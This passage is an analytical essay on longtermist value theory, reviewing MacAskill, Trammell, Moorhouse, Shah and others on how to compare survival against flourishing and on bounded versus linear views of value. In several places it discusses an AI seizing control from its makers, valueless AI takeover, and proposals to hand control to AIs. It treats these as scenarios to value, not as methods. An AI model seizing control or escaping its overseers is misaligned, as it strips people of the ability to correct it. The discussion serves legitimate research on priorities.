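Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, compared aligned and unaligned AI with a simple model. He assumed that there are a million possible sets of values and that humanity holds 1,000 of them, including his own. An aligned AI gives each of those 1,000 equal weight, so his values get 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds a random selection of the million. If it holds *S* of them, the chance that his are included is *S*/1,000,000, and their weight is then 1/*S*. Their expected weight is therefore 1/1,000,000 whatever *S* is, so aligned AI is a thousand times better by his values.

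That ratio comes from assuming that the AI's values are random, which Barnett disputes. If there is a 10% chance that the AI ends up with humanity's values, the expected weight rises to about 1 in 10,000, and aligned AI is only ten times better. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how closely an AI's values would resemble ours.

Barnett asked whether Shah should worry just as much about future humans, given that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Shah said he would worry if they had very different values, but he expects to have more in common with them than with an AI. He thinks people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy. Current training methods adjust the AI according to a score that it never receives as an input, so it may have nothing that corresponds to pleasure or pain. He gives a 20% chance that something like this is right, and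 calls the number very made up.

Barnett also expects market pressure to make AIs unusually kind and altruistic. Shah replied that he would call this a fairly successful case of alignment. The word "unaligned" is a problem here because it can cover anything from a slightly flawed assistant to a paperclip maximiser. An AI that has seized control from its makers lacks at least one value they presumably wanted it to have, a reluctance to seize control, so we should expect its other values to be further from ours than those of a typical AI.

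### Successors that people would choose

Some people, such as Dan Faggella, think we should try to build a good replacement for humanity. Faggella uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an intelligence that deserves to take over from us. On views like his, a great future must differ radically from the present in both its values and its inhabitants. Others think that a future without recognisably human values would lack everything we care about, however much its inhabitants reflected on morality. Both sides want to avoid a universe full of paperclips, so they can work together for now despite disagreeing about what should come next.

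The worthy-successor view is persuasive because it measures outcomes against the best feasible use of resources. Suppose a successor's use of the resources would be worth 0.5 and average human use is worth 0.1. Keeping humans in charge forever would then lose 0.4, ten times the 0.04 lost if the AI worth 0.06 took over. This helps only if we can tell the two AIs apart before handing over control.

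A Forethought essay on handing control to AIs that pursue the good sets a lower bar for the handover than Christiano does. It argues that the future will probably be far from ideal by default, so the handover only has to beat that default. It adds that human values will change dramatically over long periods whether or not AIs are in charge. The essay proposes a deal in which current values govern nearby space while AIs use distant regions to produce as much value as possible.

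On a linear view, this deal would give up little value even if people kept the whole Milky Way, since it is only one of about 20 billion reachable galaxies. The harder part would be trusting the AIs with all the others, and trusting them to keep to the deal once they were much more powerful than people.

### Valueless machines as the zero

MacAskill and Trammell compare work that prevents catastrophes with work that improves the futures humanity survives to see, and they count a future as a catastrophe if its value is close to 0. An AI that covers the galaxies with paperclips would produce such a future if there were no aliens. But if it takes resources that aliens would have used well, the future's value is clearly negative. Under their definition, humanity would then have "survived", and preventing the takeover would count as improving the future. They don't want their case for improving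 the future to depend on relabelling AI safety work in this way.

They therefore propose a different zero for cases where aliens are a serious possibility, set at a universe in which AIs that feel nothing take over, spread and pursue a worthless goal. The table applies both zeros to the running example, with *A* at 0.5. The second column gives the total value everyone produces with the resources humanity would use if it were alone.

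| Outcome | Total value | Zero at extinction | Zero at valueless takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible human use | 0.775 | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| Average human use | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Extinction, aliens use half | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Valueless AI and aliens | 0.025 | −0.025 | 0 |

Aliens don't lower *F* when it is measured from this new zero, contrary to what MacAskill and Trammell say, because on their own assumptions a valueless AI takes as much from the aliens as humanity would. The aliens' loss is therefore the same in both cases and cancels out. *F* is then 0.075 divided by 0.75, or 10%, the same as without aliens. The published formula gives the same result, because measuring from the takeover adds *fA*/2 back to both the numerator and the denominator. Aliens would lower *F* only if the AI took less from them than humanity would. MacAskill and Trammell's broader case for improving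 the future doesn't depend on this point, since they already suppose that *F* is about 10% without aliens.

The gaps between outcomes are the same in both columns. Replacing a valueless takeover with average human use gains 0.075, while replacing extinction with it gains 0.05. Without aliens, each replacement would gain 0.1. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 1.5 times as much as reducing extinction risk, such as from a pandemic, by the same amount. If aliens would use everything, preventing extinction gains nothing for the long-run future, but preventing the takeover still gains 0.05. Riché reaches a similar conclusion in *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, on the condition that other civilisations would claim most of the resources and use them about as well as we would.

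On these figures, a valueless takeover is worse than extinction, because extinction would leave the aliens alone. But with *A* at 0.5, an AI takeover would be better than extinction if the AI used resources more than a third as well as humans do on average.

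## 2025: a scale from extinction to the best feasible future

The 10% that MacAskill and Trammell assume for the value of humanity's future comes from a series of essays that Forethought released in August 2025. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) asks whether people who want the long-run future to go well should focus on preventing catastrophes or on improving the futures in which humanity avoids them. He thinks improving those futures deserves about as much effort as preventing catastrophes, because humanity will probably survive this century but will probably fall far short of its best. He needs a scale that can compare the loss from a catastrophe with the loss from falling short.

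### From 0 to 1

On the scale from extinction at 0 to the best feasible future at 1, Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5, and "near-best", or a eutopia, if it is worth more than 0.9.

As before, gambles against extinction determine the values in between. So if the common-sense utopia isn't mostly great, we should be willing to swap it for a 60% chance of a eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitively obvious, but they conclude that many futures that sound wonderful probably fall far short.

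The thresholds have no special importance. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, although only the second step makes the future mostly great. A value of 1 marks the 99.99th percentile, so a less likely future could score higher.

That makes the ceiling depend on the probabilities one assigns. In the invented figures used earlier, the common-sense utopia was worth 100, and a future worth 1,000,000 had a 0.01% chance. If someone halves that chance to 0.005% and adds the difference to the utopia, humanity has less than one chance in ten thousand of beating the utopia, so the utopia becomes the best feasible future. Its value rises from 0.01% to 100% of the best feasible future's, and the future worth 1,000,000 now scores 10,000 times as much as the best feasible future.

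The expected value of the future has fallen from about 130 units to about 80, but as a share of the best feasible value it has risen from 0.013% to about 80%. Evidence that lowers the best feasible value can therefore make the future look better even when its expected value has fallen, which is why MacAskill holds the best feasible value fixed when he considers how new evidence changes the expected share.

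The example has only four possible futures, so it exaggerates how abruptly the ceiling moves. But two people who agree on what every future is worth can still disagree about what share of the best feasible future's value each one achieves, because they disagree about how likely the best futures are. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask for a "well-informed" set of probabilities, but nobody has one for the next billion years.

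The zero point also has to be defined precisely, because extinction can come at different times and in different ways. A war that kills everyone slowly is worse than a painless extinction tomorrow, and extinction after a billion good years is far better than either. The simplest way to set the zero point is to suppose that everyone painlessly ceases to exist tomorrow, much as Greaves does in her definition of existential catastrophe.

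On a linear view, these details hardly affect the scale. If Earth supported ten billion people at a time for a billion years, each living a hundred years, there would be 10^17 lives. A settled Milky Way would have about 10^36, so the history on Earth, even if happy, would have almost none of the value of the best future. On a bounded view with a low ceiling, the same history could be worth nearly 1, even though it ends in extinction.

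### Surviving multiplied by flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, in which MacAskill and Trammell also make their correction for aliens, uses this scale to build a model with two variables. They derive it in four steps:

- They leave out everything before 2100, on the longtermist assumption that almost all expected value lies later.
- They give a value of 0 to futures in which humanity doesn't survive this century. The expected value of the future is then *S*, the probability of survival, multiplied by the value expected if humanity survives.
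- They treat futures that end in a catastrophe in some later century as worth roughly 0 too, because these miss most of the time available. This gives *S* × *Q* × *F*, where *Q* is the chance of surviving the later centuries (for a billion years, say) and *F* is the share of the best expected if humanity survives throughout.
- They assume that nobody can change *Q* and that it is the same whatever we do. Dividing every option by *Q* doesn't change their ranking, which leaves

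*EV* = *S* × *F*.

When MacAskill (2025) introduced the series on an online forum in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a commenter called JackM objected to the third and fourth steps, pointing out that getting through this century isn't enough if humanity goes extinct in the next one. MacAskill replied that a high long-term risk reduces the value of raising *S* and of raising *F* equally. That is right within the model, since a *Q* of 0.5 halves both gains. But this reply doesn't help assess projects that would change *Q* itself, such as settling other planets, which another commenter considered a stronger safeguard than making humanity wiser.

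MacAskill and Trammell count a future as near zero if its value lies within 0.1 percentage points of 0. They allow this margin because even a future under a hostile AI would probably have a little value. Humanity "survives" if nothing happens by 2100 that all but guarantees a near-zero future.

This band has odd results. In the original invented figures, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.01% of the best, so humanity would count as not having survived if it settled into that utopia permanently this century. On a linear view, so would a civilisation permanently confined to fewer than 20 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge a similar problem with AI takeovers and human coups, some of which count against *S* and others against *F*, but they couldn't think of a better division. They considered separating futures that humans control from those they don't,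 but found the boundary too blurry, and a future without human control may still be worth something.

### Eight times and thirty-six times

Suppose *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1, so the future is worth 0.08. Raising *S* by one percentage point gives 0.81 × 0.1, or 0.081, a gain of 0.001. Raising *F* by one percentage point gives 0.8 × 0.11, or 0.088, a gain of 0.008, which is eight times as large.

MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare the effects of cutting each shortfall by the same proportion. Cutting the 20% risk by a hundredth raises *S* by 0.002 and adds 0.0002 to the future's value. Cutting the 90% shortfall in *F* by a hundredth raises *F* by 0.009 and adds 0.0072, 36 times as much. The ratio is the same for eliminating each problem entirely. MacAskill (2025) calculates in *Introducing Better Futures* that certain survival would add 2% of the best feasible value, while achieving the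 best whenever humanity survives would add 72%. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

Their estimates cover a wide range:

| *S* | *F* | One point of *F* against one point of *S* | Equal proportional cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |

They lean towards the higher end and settle on a ratio of about 100.

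Seth Herd, another commenter, thought MacAskill was too optimistic about survival. He believed that people become more pessimistic the longer they study AI alignment, and that a risk below 10% isn't credible. Others answered that pessimists are more likely to enter the field. The argument still holds at much higher risks, though. The two problems are equally large when *S* equals *F*, so if *F* is 0.1, survival becomes the larger problem only when the risk is above 90%. At a risk of 50%, survival is still the smaller problem by a factor of 9.

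### How much of this comes from the yardstick

The ratio for proportional cuts is

*S*(1 − *F*) / [*F*(1 − *S*)].

The ratio depends heavily on the ceiling. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1,000 units and a surviving humanity can expect 100, so *F* is 0.1. If the ceiling is lowered to 125 units, for example by choosing a less extreme percentile than the 99.99th, *F* rises to 0.8, even though the possible futures and their probabilities haven't changed. With *S* at 0.8 in both cases, the ratio drops from 36 to 1.

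We can test whether this should affect anyone's decisions by comparing two projects with the same cost. The Quality project raises the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, from 100 units to 101. The Safety project raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%. Quality adds 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units of expected value, and Safety adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit.

| | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 125 |
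|---|---|---|
| *F* | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Size of the shortfall in *F* relative to the risk | 36 | 1 |
| Part of the shortfall in *F* that Quality removes | 1/900 | 1/25 |
| Part of the risk that Safety removes | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| Gain from Quality relative to Safety | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With the lower ceiling, the problem is 36 times smaller, but the same project solves a share of it that is 36 times larger. These effects cancel, so Safety comes out slightly ahead under either ceiling. The same reasoning applies when comparing single percentage points, since a point of *F* is worth 10 units under the first ceiling and 1.25 under the second.

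The cancellation requires an estimate of what the project would achieve, in units that don't change with the ceiling. People often start instead from a general sense of how much of a problem extra effort solves. MacAskill and Trammell say, for instance, that tractability usually varies less than scale or neglectedness. If each doubling of resources typically solves a tenth of a problem, one that is ten times less tractable needs about a thousand times the resources for the same progress, and they think few problems are that hard. But a tenth of the shortfall is 90 units under the first ceiling and 2.5 under the second. Applying the rule of thumb without adjusting it would make the value of the work depend on which percentile someone chose.

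A higher ceiling does matter when it reflects a discovery about what is possible, because it increases the value of making the best future more likely. Suppose a project adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that a surviving humanity reaches the best future instead of one worth 100 units. If the best future is worth 1,000 units, the project adds 0.9 units of expected value, conditional on survival. If it turns out to be worth 8,000, the project adds 7.9.

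The same distinction is relevant to *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, which argues that MacAskill understates his own case. If value is the product of hundreds of factors, an average future might be worth only 10^-20 as much as a near-best one, and improving it would probably matter more than survival even if progress were extremely hard. But the size of the gap alone doesn't establish this, because reaching a near-best future might also be 10^20 times harder. MacAskill and Trammell would also count a future worth so little as a failure to survive, because it falls within the 0.1-point band.

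The essay also objects that factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than extinction. Negative futures matter because *F* is an average. If very good and very bad futures nearly cancel out, *F* is close to 0 and the ratio becomes very large, mostly because survival is almost worthless. If *F* is negative, survival is harmful. MacAskill and Trammell assume that *F* is positive. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explains that the series leaves out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they are unlikely or unimportant.

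JackM saw this as a reason to prefer work on flourishing, which is good even if survival might be bad. Ben West replied that few projects are reliably good in practice. For example, giving digital minds rights might protect them from abuse, but digital minds could soon outnumber humans and leave humans without power. MacAskill agreed with both.

### Will people aim at the best?

Moorhouse and MacAskill's case for a low *F* starts from the claim that, on most moral views, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. People could still reach that range if they aimed for it. *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines whether people would aim for it.

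Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to share the correct moral view and act on it. People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. With advanced technology, people could instead pursue what they ultimately want, and a life designed for the greatest pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy the most preferences. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same place are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

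They take little reassurance from past moral progress. Oppressed groups won many of their rights by protesting, but chickens cannot protest, and designers could make digital minds that never complain. Wealth also doesn't reliably make people generous. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year.

AI advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and spot flaws in their reasoning, but Moorhouse and MacAskill still see an obstacle whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, most people may find the truth so alien that they ignore it. If there aren't, nothing draws people with different starting points towards the same view. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

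They put more hope in trade. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take all the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they want. But the trade works only because the majority is easy to satisfy. Two groups that each want as much of the universe as they can get have much less to offer each other.

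How much influence the correct view has then depends on how many people hold it. If the view is linear and one person in a thousand acts on it, Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that these people will make up about 1% of everyone whose wants grow with the available resources. If everyone in that larger group has equal wealth and trade adds little, about 1% of its resources will go to the best use.

Bargaining also invites threats. Someone who is indifferent to animals could threaten to torture them unless a person who cares about them gives something up. On views that give extra weight to suffering, carrying out even a few such threats could do enough harm to outweigh most of the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied this problem in any depth. They also worry that a small group could seize power before anyone with the correct view gets to bargain.

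Finally, self-interest might produce a great future without anyone aiming for one, just as it has made the world much richer. They find this unlikely, because people have little selfish reason to create happy beings who are of no use to them.

These considerations led MacAskill to raise his estimate of *F* substantially, without any new data about the future. He put it below 1% in *What We Owe the Future*, raised it to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments, and now puts it between 5% and 10%. With *S* at 0.8, the ratio for proportional cuts is 396 if *F* is 1%, 76 if it is 5%, and 36 if it is 10%. His change of mind therefore reduced the relative size of the problem by a factor of between five and eleven.

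Forethought argues that seizing power for oneself achieves little, although a low *F* might seem to recommend it because other people would use power for the wrong things. Someone who increased her share of global power a hundredfold, from a billionth to a ten-millionth, would still control almost nothing. If people's views do tend to converge, the future is worth far more, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think one person's work on survival or flourishing could plausibly do more good in that case.

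### Which worlds does safety work save?

So far the model has treated *S* and *F* as independent. But a world that narrowly escapes catastrophe may be badly run in other ways, and its future may be worth less than average.

MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, *F* is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run state, *F* is 1% and the risk is 38%. *F* therefore averages 10% and the risk averages 20%, as in the main example. Suppose someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The chance that the world is badly run is then (0.5 × 0.38) / 0.2, or 95%, and the expected value of the saved future is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. Raising *S* is therefore only about a fifth as valuable as it first seemed.

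The model defines *F* as the value expected if humanity survives. Survival is more common in the well-run state, so *F* is about 12% here instead of 10%, and the fall is even larger, at more than sixfold.

It also depends on which catastrophes the work prevents. MacAskill and Trammell assume that the prevented catastrophe is equally likely to be any of those that would have happened, and most of those happen in the badly run state. If the work instead lowers the risk by one percentage point in each state, half of the catastrophes it prevents are in the well-run state. The futures it saves are then worth 10% on average, only slightly less than 12%.

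Larks, a commenter, argued that the correlation could even be negative, because competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also driven much of human progress. A world under a single ruler might therefore be safer but worse. MacAskill accepted much of this history but doubted that the pattern would continue after AI surpasses humans, when scientific progress may no longer depend on free institutions. Ben West added that the risk from AI depends largely on technical facts, such as how hard alignment is, that have little to do with how good a surviving civilisation would be. MacAskill answered that in a well-run world, somebody else would probably have dealt with the problem already.

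That answer works better for risks that a competent government would notice than for those that surprise everyone. MacAskill and Trammell also give their own counterexample. If AI can do a lot with little computing power, takeover is more likely, but a good civilisation could also create more value with the same computers. They think the argument for a lower *F* is stronger overall, but say this is debatable.

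### Whether effort would make a difference

MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival, because most people badly want to stay alive and few worry about moral mistakes thousands of years from now. American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Some of that money should become available once people recognise the danger.

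MacAskill infers that existential risk can be high only if people fail badly at pursuing their own interests. Rohin Shah replied that people normally do fail in this way when a problem requires foresight. He noted that ageing kills nearly everyone, but people spend more on their local sports teams than on research to prevent it. Another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that a company may build dangerous AI because it expects a competitor to do so anyway, so the risk could be high even if most people act sensibly. If Shah and Mathers are right, work on survival may stay neglected for longer than MacAskill expects.

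MacAskill and Trammell also guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival, and they say that if their case fails, this is probably why. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, whereas rules for AI rights or distant galaxies usually require governments to agree. Some people will also resist, for instance because they profit from AIs without rights. Some questions may arise only after AI systems can do the research better than people can, which would make early work irrelevant. A new field may also need years to produce results, so they think this work is more promising if human-level AI is at least three years away.

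They draw hope from the history of AI safety. A decade earlier, they had been very sceptical that anyone could make progress on it, and there was almost nowhere to work or donate. Research and new organisations changed that. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and it is clearer evidence that a field can grow than of how far the field has reduced the risk.

They think the greater neglectedness and lower tractability of work on flourishing roughly cancel out. That would leave flourishing with its hundredfold advantage in scale. Combining the extremes of their guesses gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times. They claim only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable, which is sensible because they estimated tractability separately from the ceiling that produced the factor of 100.

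In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), who works for Forethought, supposes a 10% chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 10% chance of a near-best future and a 90% chance of one worth 1% as much. Bentham's Bulldog equates the extinction risk with a fall of 1.9% in the odds of a near-best future. On these assumptions the correct figure is about 1.2 percentage points, which strengthens the case for flourishing.

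Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that a concerted research effort might raise the chance of a near-best future by a few percentage points, though the essay gives no evidence for this guess. An increase of three points would do more than twice as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction, while an increase of a tenth of a point would do less good than cutting that risk from 10% to 9%.

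## 2025: how far typical futures fall short under different moral views

MacAskill's estimate that a surviving humanity will achieve only 5% to 10% of the value of the best feasible future depends partly on how few futures come close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that very few do. They suppose that humanity survives, but that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about whatever outcome is best. They ask how likely the future is then to be mostly great, meaning worth more than half as much as the best feasible future. They call a moral view "fussy" if a mostly great future is very unlikely on that view, say below 1%. The more likely it is, the more "easygoing" the view.

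People with very different moral views think that today's world falls badly short. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Many religious people believe that most of humanity follows the wrong faith, and cosmopolitans object that millions of children die each year of easily preventable diseases. All of them can hold these views without thinking the world is worse than extinction. But if any of them are right, a single flaw can remove much of a society's value while most of its members see nothing wrong.

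Wealth and technology might remove flaws like these, but Moorhouse and MacAskill list others that could persist in a rich and free society. People may own digital minds and treat them much worse than they should. They may also fill space with beings who feel constant bliss but have no friends and learn nothing. Such a future would be close to ideal if only pleasure matters, but nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge are what matter.

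Impatience could be just as costly. Suppose that in 2100 people discount each year by 2% relative to the year before. They would then accept a policy that makes the next year one unit better but every year from 2300 onwards half a unit worse. They would put the later losses at about 0.44 units in total, while over a million years the undiscounted losses come to almost 500,000. (Moorhouse and MacAskill start the losses in 2250, but they would then come to about 1.2 units, and the discounters would refuse.)

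### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the six factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02, so one very low factor is enough to remove nearly all of the future's value.

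To see how common such losses would be, they treat each factor as random, independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With *N* factors, the average product is 1/2ᴺ. The chance that the product is at most *v* is

*v* × [1 + *L* + *L*²/2 + … + *L*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)!], where *L* = −ln *v*.

For five factors, they give an average of about 0.03, a 75th percentile of 0.034 and a best feasible value of 0.48. The formula gives the same average and 75th percentile, but 0.48 is the value at the 99.9th percentile. They define the best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile, where the value is 0.64.

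| Number of factors | Average value | Best feasible value | Average as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.9% |

With five factors, only about 0.6% of futures are mostly great, so this way of valuing the future is fussy by their standard. The average share of 5% is at the bottom of MacAskill's range, but it doesn't support his estimate because the five factors are only an illustration.

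The result depends on how likely each factor is to go badly wrong. If every factor fell between 0.8 and 1, the average future would achieve about 64% of the best. The result also depends on the factors being independent, which they might not be, since how wise a society is could affect all of them. If all five factors always took the same value, the average future would achieve about 17% of the best, and 13% of futures would be mostly great.

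More factors make the shortfall bigger and harder to fix. Getting one factor completely right doubles the average value however many factors there are. The average rises from 0.031 to 0.063 with five factors, but only from 0.001 to 0.002 with ten, where the future still falls far short because of the other nine.

### When value grows with resources

On a linear view, separate regions of space contribute independently to total value, so a civilisation twice as large is twice as good if it uses its resources equally well. With about 20 billion galaxies within reach, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, assuming nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use. A mostly great future would need more than 10 billion galaxies even if people used each one perfectly. If they used each galaxy 60% as well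 as possible, they would need five sixths of the galaxies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of matter and energy probably produce far more value than almost all other uses. If so, even a civilisation of free and happy people in every galaxy would fall far short of the best. They compare this to wealth and scientific citations, where a few cases far exceed the rest, and think experiences may follow a similar pattern. They cite Bertrand Russell and Dostoevsky, though they suspect both were exaggerating. Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy.

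They also cite a survey that Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy published in 2023, which asked people to compare their two most intense experiences. More than half said the most intense was at least twice as intense as the second. This is weak evidence about value, because an experience can be intense without being good, and few people can measure how much more intense one memory is than another.

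In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi also consider evidence on the other side. Perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount of sensation. Pleasure may work similarly, but some kinds of experience could still be vastly better than others. For example, eating ice cream may be trivial next to holding a new baby, even if a parent of twins gets less than double the joy from holding both.

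MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years that are always as good as the best experiences of their lives, and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about a 1,200th of ten years, so someone who chooses the first option implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as their own best. MacAskill and Assadi think the first option is better, or at least not clearly worse. They admit that people may fail to imagine the second option, and that humans did not evolve to feel as good as possible.

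They end up agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are more than a thousand times as good as other beneficial uses. This is compatible with *No Easy Eutopia*, which relies on a much weaker claim. Even if typical uses produce a third as much value as the best one, a civilisation that fills the universe with them won't be mostly great. But the exact ratio matters a lot for the expected share, which would be 33% if typical uses are a third as good and 0.1% if they are a thousandth as good.

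Moorhouse and MacAskill add that mere uncertainty about whether a few uses are far better than the rest is enough to make the expected distribution look that way. MacAskill and Assadi are wary of this kind of reasoning. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to the best use being 10 times as good as ordinary ones, a 9% chance to 1,000 times and a 0.9% chance to 100,000 times. If she fixes the value of the ordinary uses, these possibilities add 9, 90 and 900 to the expected ratio. If the pattern continues, more extreme possibilities add even more, and the total grows without limit. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that the method gives too much weight to extreme claims.

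### Value with a ceiling

On a linear view, a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone could accept this and still think it wrong to gamble with everyone's lives. But many people would deny that the gamble is better at all, which is one reason to think that value has a ceiling.

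A simple function shows how a bounded view could work. If *x* is the amount of good, measured in utopias the size of our solar system, let its value be

*f*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*).

One utopia is then worth 0.5, ten are worth 0.91, and no number of them is worth more than 1. A future would need only slightly more than one solar system's worth of good to be mostly great.

This changes if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe may be vastly larger than the part we can observe, and may contain many flourishing alien civilisations. Suppose aliens already have the equivalent of 10^30 utopias. Humanity could add so little to that total that the value curve is nearly straight over the range we can affect. Filling all 10^22 accessible star systems with utopias would therefore add almost exactly 10^22 times as much value as filling one, and a bounded view would in practice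 rank humanity's options just as a linear view does. This argument requires aliens that nobody has observed, but if it is right, a ceiling on the value of the universe doesn't make a near-best future easier to reach. Such a ceiling also has the strange consequence that the value of what we do depends on how well things went in distant galaxies or ancient Egypt.

To avoid this, we could apply the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes. The ceiling then has to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it, but high enough that we haven't nearly reached it already. The worse of two gambles can also rank higher on such a view. In the earlier coin example, option A always added 10, while option B added nothing on heads and 22 on tails.

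If those are humanity's contributions, the function above makes A worth 0.91 and B only 0.48. But the total value of the universe is 20 or 10 under A, and 10 or 22 under B. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given total, and only B can exceed 20. B is therefore better by stochastic dominance, a principle that very few theories of rational choice reject.

### Counting good and bad separately or together

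A bounded view can combine the good and bad in a future in two ways. It can apply a bounded function *f* to each and then subtract, giving *f*(good) − *f*(bad), or subtract first and apply *f* to the result, giving *f*(good − bad), where *f*(−*x*) = −*f*(*x*). Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that has ten units of good and one of bad with a future that has five units of good and none of bad.

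| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, nothing bad |
|---|---|---|
| Counted separately | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Counted jointly | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Separate counting lets a small amount of bad greatly reduce the value of a large civilisation. If 10^22 star systems are all utopias except for one that is as bad as a utopia is good, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad −0.5, so this future isn't mostly great. The same fraction of the world's $400 trillion of wealth would be about four millionths of a cent. A higher ceiling would make the bad star system matter less, but it would also make one utopia a much smaller share of the best, and a high enough ceiling would bring back the demands of a linear view.

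Joint counting avoids this problem but creates another, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "scale tipping". Suppose millions of miserable galaxies exactly cancel out millions of happy ones, so the total is 0. Adding a utopia around one star then raises the value from 0 to 0.5, half the achievable maximum. They find it implausible that such a small change could matter so much.

Some ceilings avoid this jump. For example, a view could multiply the average wellbeing of everyone who lives by a capped function of population size. One more utopia would then hardly change the average or the result. But the value of helping people would still depend on how many others exist and how well their lives go.

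Setting a lower bound on value causes problems whether goods and bads are counted separately or jointly. Suppose a million star systems are already full of suffering, and the function values this at −0.999999. Under separate counting, a trillion times as much suffering could lower the value by only 0.000001, while a thousandth of a utopia would add about 0.001, so the trade would count as an improvement. Under joint counting, a coin flip between a trillion times as much suffering and enough good to cancel out the existing suffering would count as better than leaving things as they are.

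Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the only easygoing views are a small group that limit humanity's own contribution to value, set that limit low, and count good and bad jointly. Without a floor, such views are also unusually likely to imply that extinction is preferable. Believing that a common-sense utopia is nearly the best possible future therefore has awkward implications, but so do all the other views they discuss. Someone very confident in that belief could reasonably accept scale tipping instead of the gambles that follow from a linear view.

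### Putting moral views on one scale

Most people who think carefully about these questions remain unsure which moral view is right. One response is to average the values that different views assign to an option, weighting each value by how likely that view is to be correct. But each view's values have their own unit, so we must first normalise them to a common scale.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give this example:

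| | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If each view is equally likely to be right, the utopia's average value is 0.533, so a guaranteed utopia is as good as a 53.3% chance of the best future and a 46.7% chance of extinction. This assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views.

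Moorhouse and MacAskill then compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of the utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

On the linear view, the upside-focused option is clearly better, at 0.6 against 0.05. On the view with a ceiling and a floor, the safety-focused option is slightly better, at 0.77 against 0.6. With a ceiling only, the safety-focused option is still worth 0.77, but the upside-focused option is worth −999.3 because of the 10% chance of the worst future. The choice of normalisation affects how much each view contributes to the average, but doesn't change any of these rankings.

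One could instead assume that the gap between the worst future and the best is the same size on every view, which means dividing the first two views' values by 2 and the third's by 10,001. Another rule makes the gap between the worst future and extinction the same size on every view.

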